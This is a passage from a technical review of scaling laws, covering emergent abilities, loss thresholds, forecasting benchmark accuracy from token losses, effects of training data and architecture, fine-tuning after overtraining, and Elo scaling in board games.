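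Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, cross-entropy loss improved among small models whose scores were still close to random, so the scores missed some progress. But on three tasks where models had to write an answer, performance still jumped under metrics that give partial credit. This evidence is not conclusive, because one of those metrics, ROUGE, also responds unevenly to errors per token. On three multiple-choice tasks, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together at first, then separated at about the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply. A smooth fall in loss on the right answers therefore did not mean that small models were getting better at choosing them.

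### Jumps that remain at a loss threshold

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size to look for jumps. They trained over 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same architecture, tokenizer and mix of English and Chinese text. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores on 12 tests.

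On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996. On the other four tests, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese.

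Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. The bend at 2.2 remained. The Brier score did improve before that point, but a model could improve that much without knowing any answers. On a test where each of the four options is right equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has a Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives every option 0.25 has a score of 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability.

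They made the same objection to the LaMDA result. If the published Brier scores were averaged over the options, as their low values suggest, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks shown, and only the largest model did better. The smooth curves would then mostly show small models becoming less confident in wrong answers.

The evidence for a threshold is limited. The 28 smaller models never got clearly above chance on the four hard tests, so the rise appears only in checkpoints of three models, all trained on the same data. The continuous metrics also covered only the two exam benchmarks. The answer format may partly explain the threshold. Bhagia and colleagues' small models did not have to answer with a letter, and their MMLU results showed enough of a trend for an accurate forecast. But Du and colleagues point out that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt,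 improved from the start. They think MMLU is different because its questions are harder.

If a threshold in loss is real, it will look like a threshold in model size too. For a fixed amount of data, suppose that L = E + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ is a constant. The loss then reaches a threshold η when

N = N₀/(η − E)^(1/α)

The required model size is sensitive to the estimate of the floor, E. With α = 0.35 and a threshold 0.30 above the floor, raising the estimate of E by 0.05 makes it 1.7 times as large, if the other constants stay the same. The formula also needs a known threshold. A developer who has only seen models with a loss above 2.2 cannot derive the threshold from those models' flat scores, and its value depends on the training text and tokenizer.

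The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo defined emergence by two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. Their arithmetic experiment is good evidence that scoring can create sharpness. Du and colleagues found a flat stretch followed by a gradual climb. The climb is hard to predict from the flat stretch, even though it is not very sharp.

Later work has looked for discontinuities that do not depend on a test score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing metrics but reports discontinuous changes in internal measures of small models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to differences between training runs. When runs differ only in random seed, some may acquire an ability while others do not, so the average can rise gradually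 even if individual runs jump. The textbook-style overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes sudden emergence as contested.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can also hide opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks with known jumps, including MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian. They scored each answer by

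−(1 − p)²

where p is the right answer's share of the options' total probability. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even split among four options scores −0.56. Unlike the Brier score, this measure does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. Under it, the jump disappeared on the Persian questions but remained on MMLU and arithmetic, so a continuous metric removed some jumps and not others.

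Next, they sorted the questions by the average score of the models that were too small to show the jump. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then improved. On the easiest, it improved, declined and then improved again. For much of the range of model sizes below the jump, performance was improving on one group while declining on the other.

Suppose the average score on easy questions rises from −0.45 to −0.35 between two models, while the average on an equal number of hard questions falls from −0.67 to −0.77. The overall average is −0.56 for both models, which is also the score for an even split. It starts to rise once scores on the easy questions improve again and scores on the hard ones no longer cancel the gain.

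One hard MMLU question shows why scale might hurt at first. The question is which way heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics, and the right answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Models trained with fewer than about 3 × 10^22 operations gave this option an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't" in the question. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse than chance.

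Wu and Lo liken the pattern on easy questions to double descent. Overfitting is the usual explanation for the temporary rise in error in double descent, but it is less plausible for models that see most of their training text only once. Part of the pattern may also come from how the questions are sorted. If small models share a bias towards certain answers, questions where the bias is right will look easy and the others hard. As the models become more confident in that bias, scores on the two groups will move apart. Sorting the questions with one set of small models and plotting the scores of another would remove the effect of chance, but not the effect of a bias that all the models share.

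Wu and Lo used the pattern to forecast accuracy with a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Divide the questions into easy, medium and hard groups, using only models below the jump.
2. Fit a curve of score against the logarithm of compute for the easy group and another for the hard group. They used a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy questions and a second-degree one for the hard.
3. Extend both curves to larger models and take their average as the forecast for the whole test.
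4. Convert this to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the small models, shifted so that it matches their average accuracy.

They compared the results with a sigmoid fitted directly to the small models' accuracy. On MMLU, only their method predicted the coming rise in accuracy. On arithmetic, the sigmoid was roughly right but did not capture how the improvement accelerated.

These tests show that the small models' answers contain information that their average accuracy does not show, but the tests are not yet realistic forecasts. Wu and Lo located each threshold by eye on a plot that included the larger models. Someone forecasting a future model would not know where the jump was, or whether there would be one. A fifth-degree polynomial can also swing sharply outside the range of its data. On MMLU, the predicted curve was too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones, and the average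 was accurate because these errors largely cancelled. The method also needs a continuous score that separates easy questions from hard ones, which is difficult to find for tasks with written answers.

### Giving some tokens more weight

When loss is measured on general text, most of the tokens in the average have little to do with any particular task. Suppose only 20 tokens in a 1,000-token text require reasoning. If a model's loss on those 20 falls from 3.0 to 1.0 nats, the average loss falls by 0.04. Another model could achieve the same reduction by lowering its loss on each of the other 980 tokens by 0.041 nats, without any improvement in reasoning.

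Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, tried to find the tokens that matter by giving each one a weight. They score a model by

S = (1/n) Σ wᵢ·lᵢ

where lᵢ is its loss on token i, wᵢ is that token's weight and n is the number of characters in the text. A sigmoid then converts S into accuracy. To make models with different tokenizers comparable, the researchers spread each token's loss over its characters and regrouped the characters according to a common tokenizer.

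The weights come from a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, whose final layer they replaced with one that outputs a weight for each token. They trained only this layer. In each round, they fitted the sigmoid with the weights held fixed, then adjusted the weights to reduce the error in predicted accuracy. They learned a separate set of weights for each benchmark from the same 550 examples, most of them taken from the benchmarks.

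Ge and colleagues fitted the weights and curves to the smaller models in several open families and tested them on larger ones. They compared the results with two unweighted measures, the average loss over all tokens in the examples and the loss on the correct answers in each benchmark's test set. Converted from mean squared error, the typical errors in points of accuracy were:

| Benchmark | Weighted tokens | All tokens | Correct answers |
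|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

The weights made the errors three to five times smaller on five benchmarks but slightly larger on HellaSwag. The exception makes sense because HellaSwag's task is to find the most likely continuation of a scene, which is close to ordinary text prediction. The loss on correct answers performed worst throughout. Ge and colleagues think it is too sensitive to differences in training data between model families, whereas Bhagia and colleagues had used a similar loss within one family.

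The learned weights look reasonable in the published example, a puzzle about people swapping coloured balls. The highest weights fell on tokens that a model can predict only by keeping track of who has which ball.

The unweighted baselines had far less freedom to fit the scores. A layer with one parameter for each of the language model's internal features has far more parameters than there are models to fit, so it could give weight to tokens that match the known scores by coincidence. Testing on larger models guards against this, but smaller models from the same families were in the fit. The researchers also included early checkpoints of a model they had trained themselves in the fit, then predicted scores for its later checkpoints with a typical error of about 1 point. A family with no members in the fit would be a harder test. Forecasts were also less accurate when the examples were less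 varied, and Ge and colleagues do not yet know how to choose the best text.

### Predicting accuracy from token losses and past scores

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* drops both the average and the fixed curve. Its forecaster, NeuNeu, is a neural network with 19.5 million parameters that predicts how a language model's task score will change during training. Its inputs are the probability the language model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of web text, and the language model's accuracy on the task at earlier checkpoints, along with the amount of compute between those checkpoints.

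A series of filters condenses the token probabilities into a short list of numbers, and a transformer combines these with the accuracy history. NeuNeu then outputs a central forecast and a range of possible accuracies for a chosen amount of further compute. Its training data were 9,504 accuracy curves, one for each of 66 tasks in each of 144 public training runs. The runs covered six model sizes and 24 training datasets.

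The researchers tested NeuNeu on training runs that were not in its training data, using the first 20% of each run to predict accuracy over the rest. Its mean absolute error is 1.99 percentage points in the current version (2.04 in an earlier one), compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve fitted separately to each task. The logistic curve had the advantage of using the true average loss at each future checkpoint, but it could not use the run's accuracy so far, as NeuNeu could.

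Two simpler versions of NeuNeu show how much past accuracy matters. One received only past accuracy and achieved about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curve that the full version achieved with token probabilities. The other received past accuracy and the average token probability, and it did worse than the first on eight of ten standard tasks. On HellaSwag, the errors were 0.5 points with individual token probabilities, 0.9 with past accuracy alone and 1.8 with the average. On MMLU, all three were close to 2.

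The experiment therefore supports the idea that averaging discards useful information, but the effect is small. Most of the gain came from combining the model's scores on the same task from earlier in training with a forecaster flexible enough to use them.

NeuNeu also worked on unfamiliar models, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that is not a pure transformer. The logistic curve's error was about four times higher on these than on new runs of familiar models. NeuNeu predicted performance on 13 tasks left out of its training better than logistic curves fitted to those tasks did. Its prediction ranges were meant to contain 80% of the true scores and contained 77.6%. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve.

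Unlike a model ladder, NeuNeu needs data from the first part of the run it is forecasting, so it can help decide whether to continue a large run but not whether to start one. Its developers tested it only on multiple-choice tasks. If accuracy stays at chance for the first 20% of a run, the accuracy history contains little sign of a later rise, so the forecast has to rely on token probabilities and what happened in other runs.

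## How data, architecture and task change the relation

Most published forecasts of benchmark accuracy cover tasks on which small models had already made some progress. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) instead reexamined all 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models, tracking how each score changed as validation loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%).

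### Six kinds of curve

Lourie and colleagues called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after an exponential transformation of the loss, much like the one in Gadre and colleagues' own formula. They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups:

- **Inverse:** the score gets worse as the loss falls.
- **Nonmonotonic:** the score changes direction, for example by improving and then declining.
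- **Noisy:** the score tends to improve, but the points scatter too widely for a useful forecast.
- **Trendless:** the score shows no clear relation to the loss.
- **Breakthrough:** the score stays flat and then climbs along an S-shaped curve.

Some of this irregularity comes from the measurement. On a test with 100 questions, the score of a model that would get half of all such questions right has a standard error of 5 points. If a better model would get 54% of all such questions right, and the two models' errors are unrelated, the worse model will score higher nearly three times in ten. A steady improvement can therefore look noisy or trendless on a test of that size.

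The range of models tested matters too. A task can look trendless because every model in the study is too weak for it, so the results may show only the flat part of a breakthrough curve. So 39% is a reasonable starting estimate for a task picked from a standard collection and tested on fairly small models, but the figure may change with a different range of models.

### Changing the validation text or the test format

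When two models are trained on different text, their training losses are not comparable, so researchers measure the loss of both on the same text. Lourie and colleagues showed that the choice of this text can decide which training data looks better. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. When loss was measured on C4 text, the RedPajama models looked better because they reached a given score on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, at a higher loss. The C4 models had this apparent advantage when loss was measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

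Suppose, for example, that model A has learned only from web pages and model B from web pages and code, and both score 50% on a reading test. A has a loss of 2.8 on web text and 1.9 on code, while B has 2.9 and 1.2. If we plot scores against web loss, B's training data seems to give more ability for the same loss, because B reaches 50% at a higher loss. Plotting the same scores against code loss makes A's data look better instead. Comparing the scores at equal training compute would avoid the problem, since compute does not depend on a validation text.

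Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks across two sets of training runs, one from Gadre and colleagues and the other from a public collection called DataDecide. Performance on CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first set but followed a clean curve in the second. BoolQ showed no apparent trend in DataDecide, but only because those models covered a narrow range of losses. MMLU performance improved in both sets, with very different amounts of noise. The two projects differed in architecture, prompts, number of worked examples and, for CommonsenseQA, number of answer options. The software behind the first set also marked wrong answers as correct on another test, Social IQa, so the researchers excluded that test from their analysis.

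### Do averages and fixed recipes solve the problem?

Krajewski and colleagues found that a law predicting accuracy directly from compute fitted 12 benchmarks well, and they reject the idea that downstream scaling is generally unreliable. But they expect accuracy to be predictable for a fixed mixture of training data, and only above a compute threshold that differs from task to task. They also warn that the exponents may depend on the training recipe. Lourie and colleagues mixed tasks above and below such compute thresholds, so both results can be right.

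Bhagia and colleagues found Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, too irregular in their small models, but Krajewski and colleagues later used larger models and predicted accuracy on it to within 1.2 points.

Even under their fixed recipe, neither of the two formulas they compared was best on every benchmark. Their two-constant law had a lower average error than a more flexible law that allows the trend to bend once (2.0 points against 2.5), but each was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* goes further and argues that no simple family of formulas can cover every task, so it uses a neural network to make the forecasts instead.

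Averaging over tasks, the other common remedy, doesn't always help. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 tasks, using the small models that Bhagia and colleagues had trained. Noisier tasks again had larger forecast errors, but some single tasks were easier to predict than averages over groups of tasks. A selection of 16 MMLU subjects also distinguished real differences between models from random variation better than the full test did. Adding a task to an average adds that task's noise as well as its information, so a developer who cares about one ability may do better with a single low-noise test of it.

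### Translating one loss into another

Part of the difficulty comes from using accuracy at all. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, asked a narrower question, which was whether the loss on one text predicts the loss on another. They trained 528 models, 88 on each of six datasets that ranged from educational web pages to pure code. They then paired models that had the same number of parameters N and training tokens D but had learned from different datasets, and found that the two training losses followed

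L₁ = K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

Here L₀ and L₁ are the losses of the two models, each on its own kind of text, and E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses for those kinds of text. K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers call this a shifted power law because subtracting the irreducible losses gives an ordinary power law.

This is the same kind of relation as that between loss and suboptimality, and κ is again the ratio of the two compute exponents. A κ of 1 means the two losses approach their floors at the same rate. Across the six datasets, κ ranged only from 0.88 to 1.13, while K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72. The datasets therefore differed more in the size of the excess loss than in how quickly it shrank.

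The formula also implies that the best division of compute between parameters and tokens is the same for both datasets. L₁ always rises when L₀ rises, so whichever N and D minimize L₀ for a given budget must minimize L₁ too. That fits the common practice of using about 20 tokens per parameter on many kinds of text. However, it requires a change to the Chinchilla formula, because raising a sum of two terms to the power κ does not give a sum of the same form. Brandfonbrener and colleagues instead used

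L = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

which keeps its form when they translate it from one dataset to another.

A similar curve relates a single model's training loss to its test loss, measured on different text or on the right answers to a benchmark. Here κ varies more, and it determines whether the same drop in training loss lowers the test loss by more or less as pretraining continues. Suppose K is 1 and the excess training loss falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. If κ is 2, the first step lowers the test loss by 0.56 and the second by 0.24. If κ is 0.5, the first step lowers it by 0.24 and the second by 0.39.

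Models trained on English web text showed the first pattern when tested on code, with further gains in predicting English improving their results on code less and less. Benchmark answers more often showed the second pattern. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that benchmark tasks resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn only at large sizes or late in training.

Training data also affects the floor, which is the loss a model approaches as it scales. A model trained without code has a higher floor on code than one trained with it, and the fitted curves imply that this difference would remain even with unlimited parameters and data.

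These curves can save a lot of computation. The researchers had already trained 88 models on one dataset, so they needed to train only eight models on a new dataset to obtain a scaling law almost as good as one fitted to 88 models trained on the new dataset. A law fitted to the eight models alone was worse, and for one dataset it was very poor.

They also forecast the benchmark losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest of the small models. The table gives the average error of three methods as a percentage of the true loss. One method extrapolates from compute using eight small models trained on the new dataset. The other two also use models trained on a second dataset, including a large model. One of these translates the large model's training loss, and the other translates its benchmark loss.

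| Test | From compute | From training loss | From benchmark loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 14.3% | 10.2% | 17.6% |
| MMLU, humanities | 4.4% | 2.8% | 23.1% |
| MMLU, science and technology | 5.9% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

Translating the training loss was usually the safest choice, because benchmark losses are noisy and a fit with noise on both axes is harder to extrapolate. But these errors are in loss, and converting loss to accuracy can magnify them, so a 10% error on ARC-Easy is large. The forecasts also depend on estimates of the floors, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider those estimates the most likely cause of failure in longer extrapolations.

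### Why training data matters more than architecture

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one training recipe. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed one part of the recipe at a time, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They checked whether the new models fell on the old curve relating loss on general text to loss on benchmark answers.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, while changing the tokenizer or architecture moved it slightly. Model size, context length, learning rate and weight decay had almost no effect. The architectures included Llama, which is a transformer, and Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token.

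The following models each have about 420 million parameters and have been trained on about 8 billion tokens. The task loss is the average loss on the correct answers in five benchmarks.

| Training data | Architecture | Loss on general text | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
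| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

Switching architecture changes the task loss by at most 0.16, while switching from FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, to either of the other datasets raises it by at least 0.64. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on general text but a much higher task loss than the FineWeb-Edu models, so someone who chose a dataset by general loss would pick the wrong one for these tasks.

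Most of FineWeb-Edu's advantage comes from MMLU, where its models have a loss of about 2.2, compared with 4.5 to 5.3 for the others. On HellaSwag and PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning), the C4 models do slightly better. Which dataset is better therefore depends on the task, even within this short list.

Given this finding, a developer can compare two architectures trained on the same data by their general loss and expect the one with the lower loss to have the lower task loss too. This is only approximate, since the FineWeb-Edu Llama model has a lower general loss than the Mamba model but a higher task loss. The comparison also doesn't extend to accuracy. Mamba never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on the right answers followed the curve as well as it did on other tests.

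The 85-tokenizer experiment by Schaeffer and Koyejo, in which bits per byte barely predicted benchmark scores, is in some tension with the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. I think the range of models explains much of the difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues plotted checkpoints from early training to late, so their losses varied widely and a small shift due to the tokenizer hardly showed. Schaeffer and Koyejo varied only the tokenizer, so larger differences in training progress did not obscure its effect. A curve that describes broad progress well can still be useless for choosing between two similar models.

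Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only small models themselves. Some public models that use the same weights for reading and predicting tokens did not fit their curves. They also cite earlier work in which gradually adding layers during training changed how perplexity translated into accuracy. Models trained with unusual methods may therefore not fit the curves either.

### Comparing architectures with small models

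*Small-Scale Experiments*, which Lourie and Cho wrote with two researchers at Meta and revised in October 2026, bases a method on this shortcut. It recommends comparing model designs by their loss while keeping the data fixed, without trying to predict what the models will be able to do. If one design needs less compute to reach each level of loss, it should also need less to reach the corresponding abilities, whatever they are.

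The main obstacle is tuning hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate, because small models are very sensitive to them. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a reliable law. With 64 they could see one, but it extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A good architecture can therefore do worse in a comparison of small models just because nobody found the right settings for it.

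Many runs are therefore feasible at this scale. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

As a test, the researchers asked whether a transformer should normalize its internal values before or after each block of computation. Normalizing before gave lower losses over the sizes they tested, in line with current practice. It also gave lower losses in extrapolation when both designs shared a loss floor, but when each had its own floor, normalizing after eventually gave lower losses. Separate estimates of the floor, each from 128 runs, varied so much that the researchers could not settle the question by extrapolation. They relied instead on the curves near their data, and on the fact that normalizing after made the models harder to tune.

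The researchers checked that both designs followed the same curve from loss to accuracy, but only on a few tasks easy enough for small models. They don't claim that the curve stays the same in experiments that change the training data. Changing the data shifts the curve, and they know of no reliable small-scale substitute in that case.

### Equal loss, unequal models

Models trained on the same data to the same loss can still differ in how well they perform after further training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied models that learn to fill in hidden words. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the irreducible loss exactly and train models almost to that level. Models this close to the irreducible loss all give nearly the same probabilities for the hidden words, so any remaining differences are in their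 internal features.

To measure those differences, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier, called a linear probe, on each model's features. One set of probes was trained to identify grammatical categories. The table compares a normally trained transformer, one with an extra training objective meant to degrade its features, and a hypothetical model whose features are the true probabilities of the hidden words.

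| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Spoiled features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| True probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The hypothetical model has the lowest possible loss and the worst scores. Continuing to train after the loss had levelled off improved accuracy without a visible change in loss. So did using a larger model, which added between 2.0 and 6.9 points on three kinds of artificial text.

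Liu and colleagues attribute this to flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Near the loss floor, many settings of the weights predict equally well, but training keeps changing the weights because each batch of text is different. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, these random changes move the weights towards flatter solutions. A larger network can represent everything a smaller one can and more, so training can reach flatter solutions. In their experiments, flatter models transferred better, though the proof that flatness itself produces useful features covers only a very simple artificial language.

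Most language models are far from their loss floor, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no effect of size on tests given without further training. These results are compatible, because a difference in internal features may affect a model's answers only after further training.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case where more pretraining made a model worse after fine-tuning. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and trained each one to follow instructions. The base model kept improving between 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After instruction training on one dataset, however, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. It was roughly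 as good as a version pretrained on half as many tokens.

To investigate the cause, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. The final loss is the sum of a base loss that falls with more pretraining and a damage term that rises. For example, if the base loss goes from 2.60 to 2.52 to 2.48 while the damage goes from 0.03 to 0.05 to 0.12, the total falls from 2.63 to 2.57 and then rises to 2.60. Smaller updates during fine-tuning reduce the damage, but they also limit what the model can learn.

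The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run and had different learning rates when they were saved. The small experiments matter because they avoided this problem by training each model separately. However, the effect may be limited to extreme ratios of tokens to parameters. Springer and colleagues did not find it in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model.

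Liu and colleagues found that longer training made models less sensitive to changes in their weights, while Springer and colleagues found the opposite. The results do not directly conflict, because Liu's group worked with artificial text near the loss floor and Springer's group worked mostly with real text far above it. But neither group could have told from the pretraining loss whether sensitivity was rising or falling.

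### Molecules and translation

Chemical language models learn from molecules written as strings of symbols, and chemists then adapt them to predict properties such as toxicity. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models with up to 204 million parameters and tested them on 36 tasks. Pretraining loss fell whenever they added parameters, data or training time. Larger models also usually performed better on the tasks, but the benefits of more data soon levelled off, and in some cases performance declined.

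Longer training was the least reliable way to improve performance. For a model with 4.9 million parameters, average performance peaked before the end of the first pass through the data, although the loss continued to fall for all four passes. In linear-probe tests of the model's features, lower loss went with worse performance on 26 of the 36 tasks. Fine-tuning the whole model hid some of this, since performance levelled off early instead of declining.

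Unfamiliar molecules cannot be the whole explanation, because the model's loss also fell on the test molecules, meaning it got better at filling in missing symbols in the same molecules whose properties it had to predict. Sagawa and Kojima also tried the flatness measure that had worked for Liu and colleagues, but it did not reliably predict performance here. Their tests of data and training time used one small model, so larger models might behave differently.

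In translation, two measures of the same task can disagree. *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) studies models trained first on general text and then on translated sentences. It reports cross-entropy on the translations and BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Cross-entropy always followed its scaling law. For English to German, BLEU improved consistently as cross-entropy fell, but for English to French, BLEU sometimes rose even when cross-entropy got worse.

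The match between the pretraining text and the task seems to matter. BLEU scaled regularly for English-to-French models pretrained only on French but poorly when the pretraining text left French out, which makes sense because the model has to write French. The mismatch did not show in the cross-entropy curve, so a developer would have had to measure BLEU to find it.

### Formulas and routes

The relation is much cleaner in symbolic regression, where a model receives data points and must find the formula behind them. In *Towards Scaling Laws for Symbolic Regression*, Otte, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 6.5 to 93 million parameters on artificial problems. Over three orders of magnitude in compute, the validation loss and the share of problems solved exactly both followed power laws, with the share solved rising from about 3% to 60%.

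Several choices made this task favourable. Otte and colleagues rewrote equivalent formulas in a standard form, so the loss did not penalize a model for writing a correct answer in a different way. The training and test problems came from the same generator and used the same 100,000 basic expressions, with new constants and data points. Each formula had at most two variables, and the researchers kept whichever of the model's 128 attempts best fitted the data. They trained each configuration only once and caution that the laws may not hold for realistic problems with more variables and decimal constants.

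Even when the data and task stay fixed, parameter count may be too crude a measure of scale. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* compares 12 travelling salesman models with 1.3 to 144 million parameters, all trained on 100-city problems. The models have 6 to 42 layers, and each layer represents a city with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A single power law predicting the relative gap in tour length from parameter count was off by 34% on average.

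Separate laws for depth and width fitted far better, with average errors of about 10% and 4%, although each had only three or four models to fit. When the researchers added layers, the gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N. When they widened the layers, the exponent was only 0.24 to 0.40. They combined the two effects in a law that is approximately

gap ∝ N^(−0.5)·A^(−0.4)

where A is the number of layers divided by the width. At a fixed parameter count, doubling this ratio cuts the gap by about a quarter.

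This law predicts that a model with 9 million parameters, 42 layers and a width of 128 will have a gap about 25% smaller than one with 41.5 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 512. The smaller model did find shorter tours in the experiment. A developer extrapolating from parameter count alone would have expected the opposite.

The researchers trained all 12 models to predict the next city in good tours, but they fitted their scaling laws to the gap, not the loss. Depth might help only by lowering the next-city loss, in which case loss could still rank the models correctly. Or deeper models might find shorter tours at the same loss. Plotting the gap against the loss for these 12 models would show which is true.

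## Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling

When Weissman and colleagues trained routing models by reinforcement learning, the actor loss stayed near zero however good the tours were, because it compared each tour with a baseline that improved along with the model. The same thing happens with language models. In the standard method that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, take as their starting point, the model writes several answers to one question, a checker gives each a reward, and the baseline is the group's average reward. Training favours answers with a positive advantage:

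advantage = reward − average reward of the group

The advantages average zero whether the model gets 4 or 12 of 16 answers right. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero. A loss built from these advantages therefore cannot show whether the model can answer the question.

The data also change during reinforcement learning, because each model learns from its own answers, which differ every time its weights change. Pretrained models, by contrast, can be tested on the same text. Researchers therefore fit reinforcement learning scaling laws to the score instead of the loss. But people design the rewards by hand, and the score is not guaranteed to rise smoothly.

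### Playing strength in Hex

Competitive games have a measure that often does rise smoothly. An Elo rating turns the results of many matches into a number for each player, such that the difference Δ between two ratings gives the stronger player's chance of winning:

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. The networks learned with AlphaZero, a method in which a network plays against itself and uses a tree search to find better moves than it would choose alone. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. At these sizes an existing program plays perfectly, and Jones set its rating to zero. Between the level of random play and that ceiling, the best rating for a given amount of training compute C on a board of width b was roughly

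Elo = 510·log₁₀C − 430b − 4,400

Ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points, and a network with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Adding a row and a column to the board lowers a network's rating by 430 points, and making up the loss takes seven times the compute. A network with just enough compute for perfect play on a 7 × 7 board would fall 430 points short of perfect play on 8 × 8, which would give it about an 8% chance of beating a perfect player.

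Unlike the Chinchilla formula, this law has a term for problem size. When Jones fitted it to small boards alone, it predicted the results on larger ones, with an error that shrank exponentially as he added board sizes to the fit. A bigger search during play could make up for less training. Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed a search about 15 times smaller at the same playing strength.

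We can't assume that the law holds for other tasks. Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, which is false in games like rock-paper-scissors. Hex also has simple rules, and Jones suspected that its smooth scaling might be unusual. But *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Elo grows similarly with the logarithm of compute in Connect Four and Pentago, which suggests that Hex isn't unique.

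### Using compute as the score

Many tasks have no opponent. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little more skill to average 15 or 20, so the average score (called the mean return) rises unevenly with skill.

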